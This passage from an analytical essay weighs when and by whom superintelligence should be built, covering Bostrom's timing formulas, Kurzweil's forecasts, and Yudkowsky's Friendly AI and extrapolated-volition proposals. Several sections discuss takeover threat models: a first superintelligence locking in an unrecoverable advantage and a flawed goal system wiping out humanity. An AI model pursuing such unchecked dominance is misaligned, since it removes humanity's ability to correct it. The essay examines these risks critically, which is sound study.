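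The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now matters as much as next year. Bostrom tries discounting future years at 3% a year. Under his formulas, 1,400 years of expected life are then worth about 33 years and 40 are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44%.

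His next model asks how long to wait. It assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. If p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it declines, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ is the rate afterwards, the best time to launch is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. The idea is to wait for as long as another year's work would save more people than would die during the year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others, with no discounting:

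| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting gains little, so it makes sense to launch early. If it is fast, the work is soon done and a short wait is enough.

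Bostrom's model overstates the case for haste because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate produces the right average of 40 years left, but most people face a much lower risk for decades and a much higher one in old age. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.76% of people die each year, so the model puts too many deaths in the early years and overstates the harm of short delays. With 0.76% in the formula, the best wait for an initial risk of 20% that shrinks by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less if one allows for today's population growing older. A moderate risk can therefore justify a long delay even on a strictly person-affecting view.

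Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI would otherwise take ten years, the initial risk is 20%, and people can control the pace. The best plan in that case, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get AGI as soon as possible and then pause for about sixteen months before launching it.

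The case for racing to AGI depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress. The plan also requires developers to pause once they reach AGI. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause, but he notes that any current lead is only a few months. A sixteen-month pause would therefore need the cooperation of rivals, and a race to AGI would give them little reason to trust one another. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, some of which Yudkowsky had raised in 2000, such as driving the work underground or into less cooperative states. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

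Different people would want different launch dates. An 80-year-old may not survive a ten-year delay, but a healthy 20-year-old very probably will and can wait until the risk is lower. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favour haste. But if medicine made great progress against ageing without AGI, everyone could wait longer. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with an initial risk of 50%, such progress lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

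The surgery comparison leaves out consent, since a patient decides about her own operation but whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom thinks developers should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to a thousand. If he's right, maximising people's expected years of life may lead to a choice they would refuse. Bostrom does allow for some risk aversion, which lengthens the recommended delays, but he bases the amount on research into ordinary health choices.

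Readers on LessWrong pointed out that Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* also omits outcomes worse than death. A few powerful people, for example, could use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A patient would reasonably want much better odds for surgery that might leave them in endless pain than for surgery that might kill them.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

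Bostrom had earlier become known for putting safety ahead of speed. In the 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that advanced technology could allow an enormous number of people to live happily across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses an enormous number of worthwhile lives. Although this seems to favor haste, he concluded that standard utilitarians, who count possible future people equally with the living, should focus on making development as safe as possible rather than on speeding it up.

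Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years after it spreads into space. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, which equals the loss from ten million years of delay. On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The threshold was 0.67 percentage points when only living people counted.

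People who favour haste can reply that this gives far too much weight to people who may never exist. They can argue that someone who dies of cancer next year loses something, while someone who is never born is deprived of nothing. One commenter on LessWrong argued that most people in practice care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. As evidence, he cited falling birth rates and climate change, where people have put cheap fuel ahead of later generations. Bostrom agreed that governments are closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally, though he said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered.

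But people can give future generations less weight than the living and still give them some. Governments plan for nuclear waste to stay buried for hundreds of years, and many people would be horrified if humanity died out, even if everyone now alive lived happily to the end. Suppose a person cares about humanity's entire future as much as about the people alive today. Extinction is then twice as bad as before, while a year's delay does about as much harm as before, so the threshold falls from 0.67 points to about 0.33. If she cares about the future ten times as much as about the living, it falls to about 0.06. One can therefore reject Bostrom's 2003 argument and still want much more caution than his 2026 calculations support.

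Bostrom's two papers begin from different values, so they don't contradict each other. He had already noted in his 2014 book that the person-affecting view favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book.

Yudkowsky's fear of superweapons remains a reason for haste even if future people count fully, because a superweapon could destroy the future as well as the living. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the danger of launching a superintelligence with the dangers that build up while waiting for it. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He added that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. People who put future generations first can therefore still support haste, but only if they think the other threats are serious enough and that a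 superintelligence would reduce them.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's case for haste assumed that a superintelligence would probably do the right thing. In the Principles, he recalled once being sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical". When he revised the text in April 2001, he still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would include kindness towards people. He had begun to work on Friendly AI by then, though he later said he had seen this as just a precaution.

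In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traces the change to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, in which an imaginary physical effect forced certain outcomes without any mind to choose them. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, saw that all three push the future into a small part of what is possible, and called such a thing an optimization process. An AI of this kind would have a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and some way of ranking the outcomes. It could steer the future anywhere, depending on the ranking, and nothing in the process would make it prefer outcomes that are good for people.

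He then looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997. He decided that, if it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy that nobody would use.

He had preferred a superintelligence to a superweapon because he trusted the superintelligence not to be blindly destructive. This removed that reason. If a superintelligence could kill everyone as pointlessly as a weapon could, getting it first was no longer obviously better.

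In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates the realisation to late 2002. He had never had any code ready to run, but he took no comfort from that because he had intended to build a superintelligence. He also re-examined his careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. He had claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but he saw that he had never really believed one could happen. He had also argued, as others still did, that if he stopped to work on safety, less careful projects would finish first. He came to think that this was the wrong comparison, since even the best available project could kill everyone.

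Yudkowsky's new rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. Taken literally, this sets no limit on how long people should wait or how many may die in the meantime, and he had once refused to accept those deaths. But he had also come to believe that his own design would certainly have been fatal, and when the risk is that high, even someone who cares only about people now alive should not go ahead. In Bostrom's timing model, it is best never to launch if the risk is 99% and safety work makes no progress. Yudkowsky now wants an international ban.

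## Kurzweil's view that exponential trends fix the date

Yudkowsky in 2000 wanted people to bring the singularity sooner. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks the growth of computing already shows roughly when it will come. His companies worked on machines that read print and recognise speech. He began to study technological trends in the 1970s, having decided that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not technical failure. An inventor has to design for the computers that will be on sale when the product is finished, so Kurzweil started projecting their price and power a few years ahead. His forecast of the singularity extends the same kind of projection over decades.

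### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He counted technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to appear and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, while the World Wide Web spread in a few years. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and built them by hand, but later engineers used computers to design new ones.

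Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Continuous doubling gives about 15,000, so he seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade. A bigger problem is that progress in general has no unit of measurement. Any list of milestones depends on who draws it up, and recent inventions are easier to remember than old ones.

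Kurzweil's dates depend mainly on the price of computing, which is much easier to measure. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy, adjusted for inflation. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of this trend, which had already run through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors before integrated circuits.

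Kurzweil offers a small model to explain the trend. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, so it grows exponentially, and computing power grows along with it. If one doubling takes two years, every later doubling also takes two years.

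But the doubling times in his data were getting shorter, so Kurzweil added a third quantity, N, for the amount people spend on computing. As computers improve, people buy more of them, and he assumes that N also grows exponentially. Knowledge then grows at the rate dW/dt = bNV, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. He calls this "double" exponential growth. The formula he prints for it is wrong, because it simplifies to an exponent that grows only with the square of time. His conclusion still holds, because solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential.

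A quantity that doubles every year never becomes infinite, and neither does one whose doubling time shrinks in the way Kurzweil describes. For computing power to become infinite at a particular time, it would have to grow at a rate proportional to something like its own square. Kurzweil acknowledges this, writing that growth rates "remain finite" and that the change will look like a sudden break only to people with our present limits. He uses "the singularity" to mean a period when technology changes so fast that it seems to rupture human history. The curve doesn't show where such a period begins, so he had to choose a threshold himself.

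### From the price of computing to 2029 and 2045

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimates the computing power of the human brain. He assumes that it has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains by about 2049.

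Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a slightly lower figure of 10¹⁶ and predicted that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2020. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, which is roughly how he arrives at 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do".

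Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power have a fairly small effect on Kurzweil's date. He allows that copying every detail of every neuron might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his lower estimate. Under the growth formula he published in 2001, a thousand-dollar computer would reach the higher figure only about nine years later.

The decade Kurzweil gave for software is much less secure than the one for hardware, because no price curve predicts it. He admitted that enough hardware doesn't by itself produce intelligence. He expected researchers to get the software mainly by copying the brain's design, and he pointed out that brain scanners were improving exponentially. He thought that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries and record the brain from inside. If he was wrong about any of this, the delay could be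 any length, since exponential growth in hardware doesn't make up for not knowing what software to run.

To set a date for the singularity itself, Kurzweil compares the computing power people buy in a year with the combined power of all human brains, which he estimates at 10²⁶ calculations per second.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys (calculations per second) | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
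| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Computing power added in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | About equal | A billion times greater |

Kurzweil sets the singularity at 2045 because he says a billionfold increase in intelligence would be a profound expansion of it. He rejects the early 2030s because merely matching human intelligence would not be. But he gives no reason for choosing a billion over some other large number. His 2001 formula gives a date about seven years earlier with a threshold of a million, and about six years later with a trillion. Even if the trend holds perfectly, the date could move by more than a decade depending on what one counts as profound. His figure also counts calculations, and a billion times as much calculation might produce far less than a billion times as much intelligence, if that phrase means anything definite.

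Kurzweil has nevertheless stuck to both dates. He was already predicting 2029 in 2002, and *Machines of Loving Grace* describes him as repeatedly claiming it. In 2020 his website announced a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, for 2022, but it came out in 2024.

### Merge, defend, and give up very little

If machines are going to overtake people, Kurzweil thinks people should join them. He expects tiny robots in the brain to connect neurons directly to computers. The computers would at first assist a person's mind and later make up most of it. He advises people to look after their health until then, so that they live long enough to benefit. He calls the resulting intelligence human even when almost none of it is biological, because it will have grown out of human civilisation. He thinks the superhuman minds will seem to people who refuse enhancement like "transcendent servants" that can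 satisfy their wishes with a trivial part of their power.

The trend in computing doesn't support that last prediction. It might show that such minds would easily have the resources to look after everyone, but not that they would want to. Calling them human adds little support, since humans have often treated weaker groups badly.

Kurzweil took the dangers seriously. He and Bill Joy often appeared together as optimist and pessimist, but Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy's claim that self-replicating technologies were feasible. They disagreed about what to give up. Kurzweil supports "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning avoiding particular dangerous designs. For example, he endorsed a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build anything able to copy itself in the natural environment. Another proposal would require every replicator to get its instructions from a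 secure central server, which could withhold them.

Kurzweil opposes giving up whole fields of technology. He argues that nanotechnology is where miniaturisation leads, and that researchers are pursuing it in many separate projects for their own reasons. He thinks only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop them all. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he expects a ban to drive the work underground, and he adds that responsible researchers would then lack the tools to build defences.

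Kurzweil offers the computer virus as a test case, a self-copying program that did not exist a few decades earlier. Defenders responded quickly, and the damage has been small compared with the benefits of computers. He concedes that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but says this strengthens his point, because people release them more readily and defend against them less seriously than they would if lives were at stake. This overlooks that the defences became so good because defenders survived thousands of attacks and learned from them, while a sufficiently deadly replicator might not leave anyone to learn from it.

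In Kurzweil's 2005 book, each defence against a dangerous technology becomes the next threat. Engineered viruses remain a threat until the 2020s, when robots in the bloodstream can destroy them. Those robots could themselves run out of control until strong AI, meaning AI at or above the human level, can contain them. Strong AI is then the gravest danger, and Kurzweil names no further defence against it. He writes that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and that nobody can yet devise a strategy certain to give future AI human values.

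### The quarrel of 2002

In June 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told a mailing list of singularitarians that Kurzweil was helping people understand the singularity, and presumably hoped to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, disagreed completely. As far as he could tell, Kurzweil wanted only to predict the singularity. Whenever Yudkowsky raised the possibility of influencing it, Kurzweil responded with "blank incomprehension".

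Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil argued against any role for individuals in order to persuade his audience. He saw himself and his readers as people with a cause, but called Kurzweil a man with an idea, who wins an argument when he convinces his audience that the singularity will happen. If Kurzweil admitted that someone's efforts could make it better or sooner, he would also be admitting that without those efforts it might go badly or not happen, and his case would look weaker.

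This is unfair as a description of everything Kurzweil believed. In his essay, published seventeen months earlier, he had included guidelines for nanotechnologists, called for regulators and technical defences, and said that the story of the century was not yet written. He clearly thought that people's choices would affect how many people the new technologies killed.

Yudkowsky was right, more narrowly, that Kurzweil's 2001 essay leaves nothing for anyone to do about when the first superhuman AI arrives or what goals it has. Kurzweil says there that to stop progress towards intelligent machines "we would have to repeal capitalism", and the defences he describes are against microbes, nanobots and people who misuse them. By 2005 he had come somewhat closer to Yudkowsky, whose proposals for Friendly AI he called useful for discussion. He also wrote about securing a "constructive" singularity,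 which implies that other outcomes are possible, and he asked for far more investment in defensive technology.

Yudkowsky's second complaint, which I. J. Good might have shared, was that Kurzweil didn't expect superhuman AI to speed up progress. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the singularity would not begin to tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040. When Yudkowsky asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was describing ordinary industrial progress, which would produce superintelligences like any other product and then continue at the same pace.

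Kurzweil's formula supports this complaint. Under it, computing power per dollar doubles about every eleven months in 2023 and about every eight in 2045, long after machines have overtaken their designers. Yet in the same essay he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, and says that one of their years would be like a millennium. If scientists like these were designing computers, it's hard to see why a doubling should still take eight months. Kurzweil could reply that his model already includes the help computers give in designing computers. But he fitted it to a century in which people did nearly all the thinking, so it can't show what happens when they no longer do.

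### How his forecasts have turned out

Kurzweil often points to his record, and he has had reason to care about it. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* remarks that his enterprises all depend on his credibility.

In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made dozens of forecasts for 2009 and for 2019. Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the 2009 forecasts topic by topic in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. In one version of his count, reported by IEEE Spectrum, he graded 108 predictions and called 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94%.

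Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasting at Oxford, organised independent grading of the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book. The graders found them about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also used the book as one of five case studies in judging AI forecasts.

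For 2019 he recruited a larger group through LessWrong. As *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* explains, each volunteer received 105 predictions in random order and graded them on a five-point scale from true to false. Thirty-four people returned grades, 24 of them for the whole list, making 3,078 judgements in all. The results, which Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* summarises, were much worse than for 2009:

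- true: 12%
- weakly true: 12%
- cannot decide: 10%
- weakly false: 15%
- false: 52%

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did particularly badly. He had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room, and convincing artificial touch to be widely available. Several such forecasts failed together, so the 105 predictions are not independent tests.

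Kurzweil's 94% was for his forecasts for 2009, so it should be compared with Armstrong's figure of about half for that year, not with the 24% for 2019. Much of the gap probably comes from vague wording. One forecast concerned machines that handle routine business transactions. A generous grader can count an automated phone menu that recognises a few fixed words, while a stricter one will want a machine that understands ordinary speech. Critics of Kurzweil's own grading found that he had settled nearly every ambiguity in his favour. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's grading for 2009, suggested that outsiders might be too harsh. If they misread a prediction, they grade a claim Kurzweil never made, and most random claims about the future are false. Hostility to the whole idea is a less likely explanation, given where Armstrong found his volunteers.

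On these gradings, about half of Kurzweil's forecasts for ten years ahead came true, and about a quarter of those for twenty years ahead. His dates of 2029 and 2045 were further ahead still. In his defence, most of the graded forecasts were about products and habits, whereas the law of accelerating returns is about the price and power of technology, which don't determine whether people will use a product. But the 2029 date also depends on predicting what cheap computing will lead to, in this case a machine with a particular ability, and his record on predictions of that kind is poor.

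### Can the trend last?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts from growth curves, objected that exponential growth levels off. Rabbits in a new country multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and the graph of their numbers then bends into an S. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. At a tenth of its final height, the curve is only about 10% below the exponential it started on. If it has been doubling every year, it will reach half its final height about three years later, and after that it can double only once more. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a century of steady growth in computing whether a ceiling is close.

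Kurzweil agrees about individual technologies. He predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide. *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2020) restates his reply that overall growth consists of a cascade of S-curves. As one technology nears its limit, investors fund the search for another, which is usually already in use in a small market. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then portable radios with transistors were already on sale.

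He also argues that the physical limit on computing power is very high. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in theory perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and Kurzweil thinks that even a computer of that mass that stays cool could perform 10⁴². His forecast for 2045 requires only 10²⁶ operations per second for a thousand dollars.

This means that physics need not stop the trend before 2045, but engineering limits or cost still could. The trend has survived four changes of technology, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that it will survive a fifth. Kurzweil expected the next change to be to three-dimensional circuits, with carbon nanotubes as a leading candidate, but developers today still train AI on chips made of silicon transistors.

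Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked a different part of the argument in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but argued that the software would not be ready by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding it in time would require a massive acceleration of science, but they expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress instead. In the passage reproduced in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular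 job, so learning how one part works may reveal little about the next.

Kurzweil's model would change a good deal if discoveries got harder as knowledge grew. If having four times the knowledge halved what each unit of computing adds to it, for example, knowledge would grow only with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Exponentially rising spending would restore exponential growth, but only for as long as people kept increasing the spending.

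Kurzweil answers this kind of objection by saying that the brain "is not of infinite complexity", that knowledge of it is growing exponentially, and that researchers already have working models of several dozen regions. He compares the task to sequencing the human genome. Critics said early on that the sequencing would take thousands of years at the speed then possible, but scientists finished the fifteen-year project slightly ahead of schedule.

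The comparison with genome sequencing works for scanning the brain, since better machines can speed up both kinds of measurement. It works less well for understanding the brain, the part Allen and Greaves doubted. Biologists had the genome's full sequence long before they knew what most of it did.

But the complexity brake is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's route to human-level AI than to his date. Allen and Greaves listed building an equivalent from scratch as an alternative to copying the brain, and developers have since made most of their progress that way, by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text without a detailed map of the brain. Kurzweil had mentioned something like this in 2001, when he predicted that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature, but he treated it as a supplement to copying the brain. If machines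 reach the human level by 2029, his date will have been right even though he was largely wrong about the method.

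## The view that careful builders should create it first

When Yudkowsky no longer wanted to rush, he still believed that somebody would build a superintelligence whatever he did. If he was right, people who worry about the danger gain nothing by staying out, because they leave the work to others who worry less, and so they should try to build it first themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, have both given versions of this argument as a reason for existing.

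The argument has four steps:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence, if it is possible at all.
2. The first one may gain an advantage that nobody can later undo.
3. Some builders would take more care than others, and their care would improve the result.
4. So the careful ones should try to be first.

The first step holds only if every ban eventually fails. The second holds only if the leading system extends its lead by improving itself or gathering resources faster than its rivals can. If ten systems reach the same level within a few months and none pulls ahead, which came first matters little, and carelessness by the tenth builder could still be fatal. The third step holds only if careful people can find, in time, a way to make a superintelligence safe that doesn't slow them down so much that they lose the race.

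Even if all three steps are true, the conclusion also requires that the careful builders have a fair chance of winning, stay careful while they race, and not make everyone else go faster by joining in.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was an early attempt to act on this argument. It began with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins and at first aimed to speed up AI, but by the summer of 2001 it had published a plan for making AI safe. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described at near book length how to design a mind that would want to benefit people. Yudkowsky wrote it more than a year before he lost faith in his earlier work, so it shows the programme when he was most confident in it.

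Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false, since it would fail as the AI became more intelligent. He also rejected restraints on a hostile AI, because he thought that if it ever stopped wanting to be Friendly, the builders had already lost. He didn't expect a machine to develop selfishness or a lust for power by itself. Evolution had built these traits into humans over millions of years, and he thought they were extremely unlikely to appear in source code by chance. This argument covers only human vices, and Yudkowsky later realised that a machine could wipe out humanity without them.

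He didn't want to write his own morality into the AI either, because a fixed list of rules would preserve its writers' mistakes forever. A Friendly AI would have to understand why it was given its instructions and correct any that were wrong. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so an AI that shared this aim could find out which side is safer and direct the traffic there. The example suits his argument because the parties disagree only about a fact.

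Yudkowsky thought being first mattered because he doubted that many superintelligences could coexist. If each new one ruled its own territory, most might be benign, but sooner or later one would attack the rest. He expected the first Friendly AI to prevent this by becoming a kind of operating system for the solar system. It would offer everyone then alive a six-billionth share of the solar system and intervene only when somebody tried to harm somebody else. He stressed that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to do this, and that it might decide against it. But if the first system can supervise all later ones, so can a flawed first system, and then no later builder can correct the flaw.

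He rejected regulation because he expected a committee to enforce whatever sounded plausible, probably unbreakable commands like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A court could check that a project had included a required feature but not that the feature worked. He also rejected Bill Joy's proposal to give up the technology, replying that there was no "we" able to do so and inviting its supporters to try getting rid of nuclear weapons first. (Persuading states to surrender a weapon they already have may be harder than stopping them from building a new one.) He recommended "selective support", which means choosing the technology you want to arrive first and speeding up its development.

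Yudkowsky also argued that more computing power reduces the skill needed to build an AI, but not the skill needed to make one Friendly. Each year of delay would therefore let less skilled people build one, until a lone hacker could do it or one could arise by accident. For this reason, he wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after AI first became feasible. With abundant computing power, crude methods such as directed evolution would catch up with careful design. At that point, he thought, humanity might come through safely with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

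Computers did become far more powerful, but training the most capable systems now takes so much computing power that only a few very rich organisations can do it. So far this has kept the number of leading projects closer to ten than to a hundred. It also makes those projects easier for a government to find than a lone hacker would be.

The third step of the argument depended on Yudkowsky's estimate that making an AI Friendly would take no more than a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI, so care would slow a project only slightly. If the builders slowed the AI's growth to check on it, they would have to keep the delay short enough that no careless rival overtook them. He gave no evidence for the estimate, and within three years he was calling the design of a goal system that doesn't wipe out humanity "the hard part".

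He had also changed his mind about who the careless builders would be. In 2001 he trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get Friendliness right. By 2004 he worried more about bright, well-meaning researchers with venture capital than about terrorists.

### What people would want if they knew more

The 2001 plan included little guidance on what a Friendly AI should do when people disagree about more than facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on that.

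Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. If you hand Fred box A, you give him what he asked for but not what he wanted. A better-informed Fred would have asked for box B, and Yudkowsky calls this hypothetical choice Fred's volition.

The AI would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The third condition deals with desires that people would rather not have. For example, Fred might want to murder Steve out of hatred, but also believe that hatred never justifies killing and hope to outgrow his own. If he were more the person he wishes he were, he wouldn't choose the murder. The fourth condition is there because people change one another's minds, so predicting what each person would think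 alone would be misleading.

The AI would then look for agreement among billions of these predicted wishes. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. He also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves attached huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would justify stopping anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with them.

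He intended all this only as a starting point. The system's most important job would be to find out what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. Within two days of drafting the essay, he had decided that even his rules about agreement belonged in that later stage, because a system required to compromise on everything would have no way to end that requirement.

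To test whether the scheme was fair, Yudkowsky imagined programmers from al-Qaeda who could build a superintelligence and honestly feared ruining the future. They would ignore him if he told them to adopt his values, just as he would ignore them. He concluded that the best advice either side could give the other was to distrust their present selves and consult everybody, so he resolved to follow it. He repeats in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the builders must not impress their personal values on the AI, and says it is therefore unfair to describe the project as declaring total war on the rest of humanity. This addresses the complaint about whose values win, but not the objection to a small team launching such a system without asking, however fair the system may be.

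Twenty years later, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) still called the proposal perhaps the most popular account of what an AI should optimise. The proposal has faced two main objections.

People's wishes may not converge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that today's moral agreement tells us little about whether they will. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of both, they will turn to what they value for its own sake. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants their preferences satisfied will then want increasingly different worlds. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought grants that superintelligent advisers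 could clear up disagreements that rest on errors of fact or logic. But people who begin with different values, or who reflect in different ways, could still reach different conclusions without making any mistakes.

*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) replies that the proposal doesn't require everyone to agree about everything. With enough resources, groups with different values might live alongside one another, as many do now. Yudkowsky had also allowed for disagreement. Where predictions of what people would want diverged, the AI was to leave the choice open, and if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it was to shut down visibly and safely.

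The argument for being first assumes that other people are about to launch something worse, in which case a safe shutdown helps much less. A careful project whose AI found no coherent human wish would have used up its lead and have nothing to launch. Yudkowsky would have let the programmers try again, with perhaps three attempts in total, using alternatives such as an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Each alternative relies more heavily on the programmers' own judgement, and the scheme was supposed to avoid that reliance.

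People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to deprive the other 20% of any say, or to let anyone create and torture conscious minds on their own computers. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three in ten of the rights wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who could look at the predicted outcome and only approve or reject it.

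The other objection is that someone must choose the procedure, including whose wishes count, how to improve people in the prediction, and how far to go. For example, an AI that followed each individual's wishes separately might turn a baby into a bizarre super-infant, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult human. If the AI pooled everyone's wishes, adults would in effect decide for the baby. Yudkowsky chose pooling because a collective could later vote to leave individuals alone, whereas he thought a system of separate individual wishes could never revise its own rules. He conceded that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision", and that his design was wrong if libertarians are right about coercion.

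The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general difficulty in *On the limits of idealized values*. He had been inclined to think that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value, but he came to doubt that this gives anyone an authoritative standard. He worries that the view is circular, often gives no definite answer, and makes people too passive about what they become. For example, a man might end up with different values depending on whether he learned a great deal before or after becoming calmer. Someone would have to choose which of these two futures is the better guide, and they would need values of their own to do so.

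Yudkowsky hoped the AI could survey the possible procedures and see whether one stood out. If several were equally good by their own standards, he didn't much mind which one was used, as long as the result was a nice place to live. That may satisfy the builders, but other people would have to live with the choice too.

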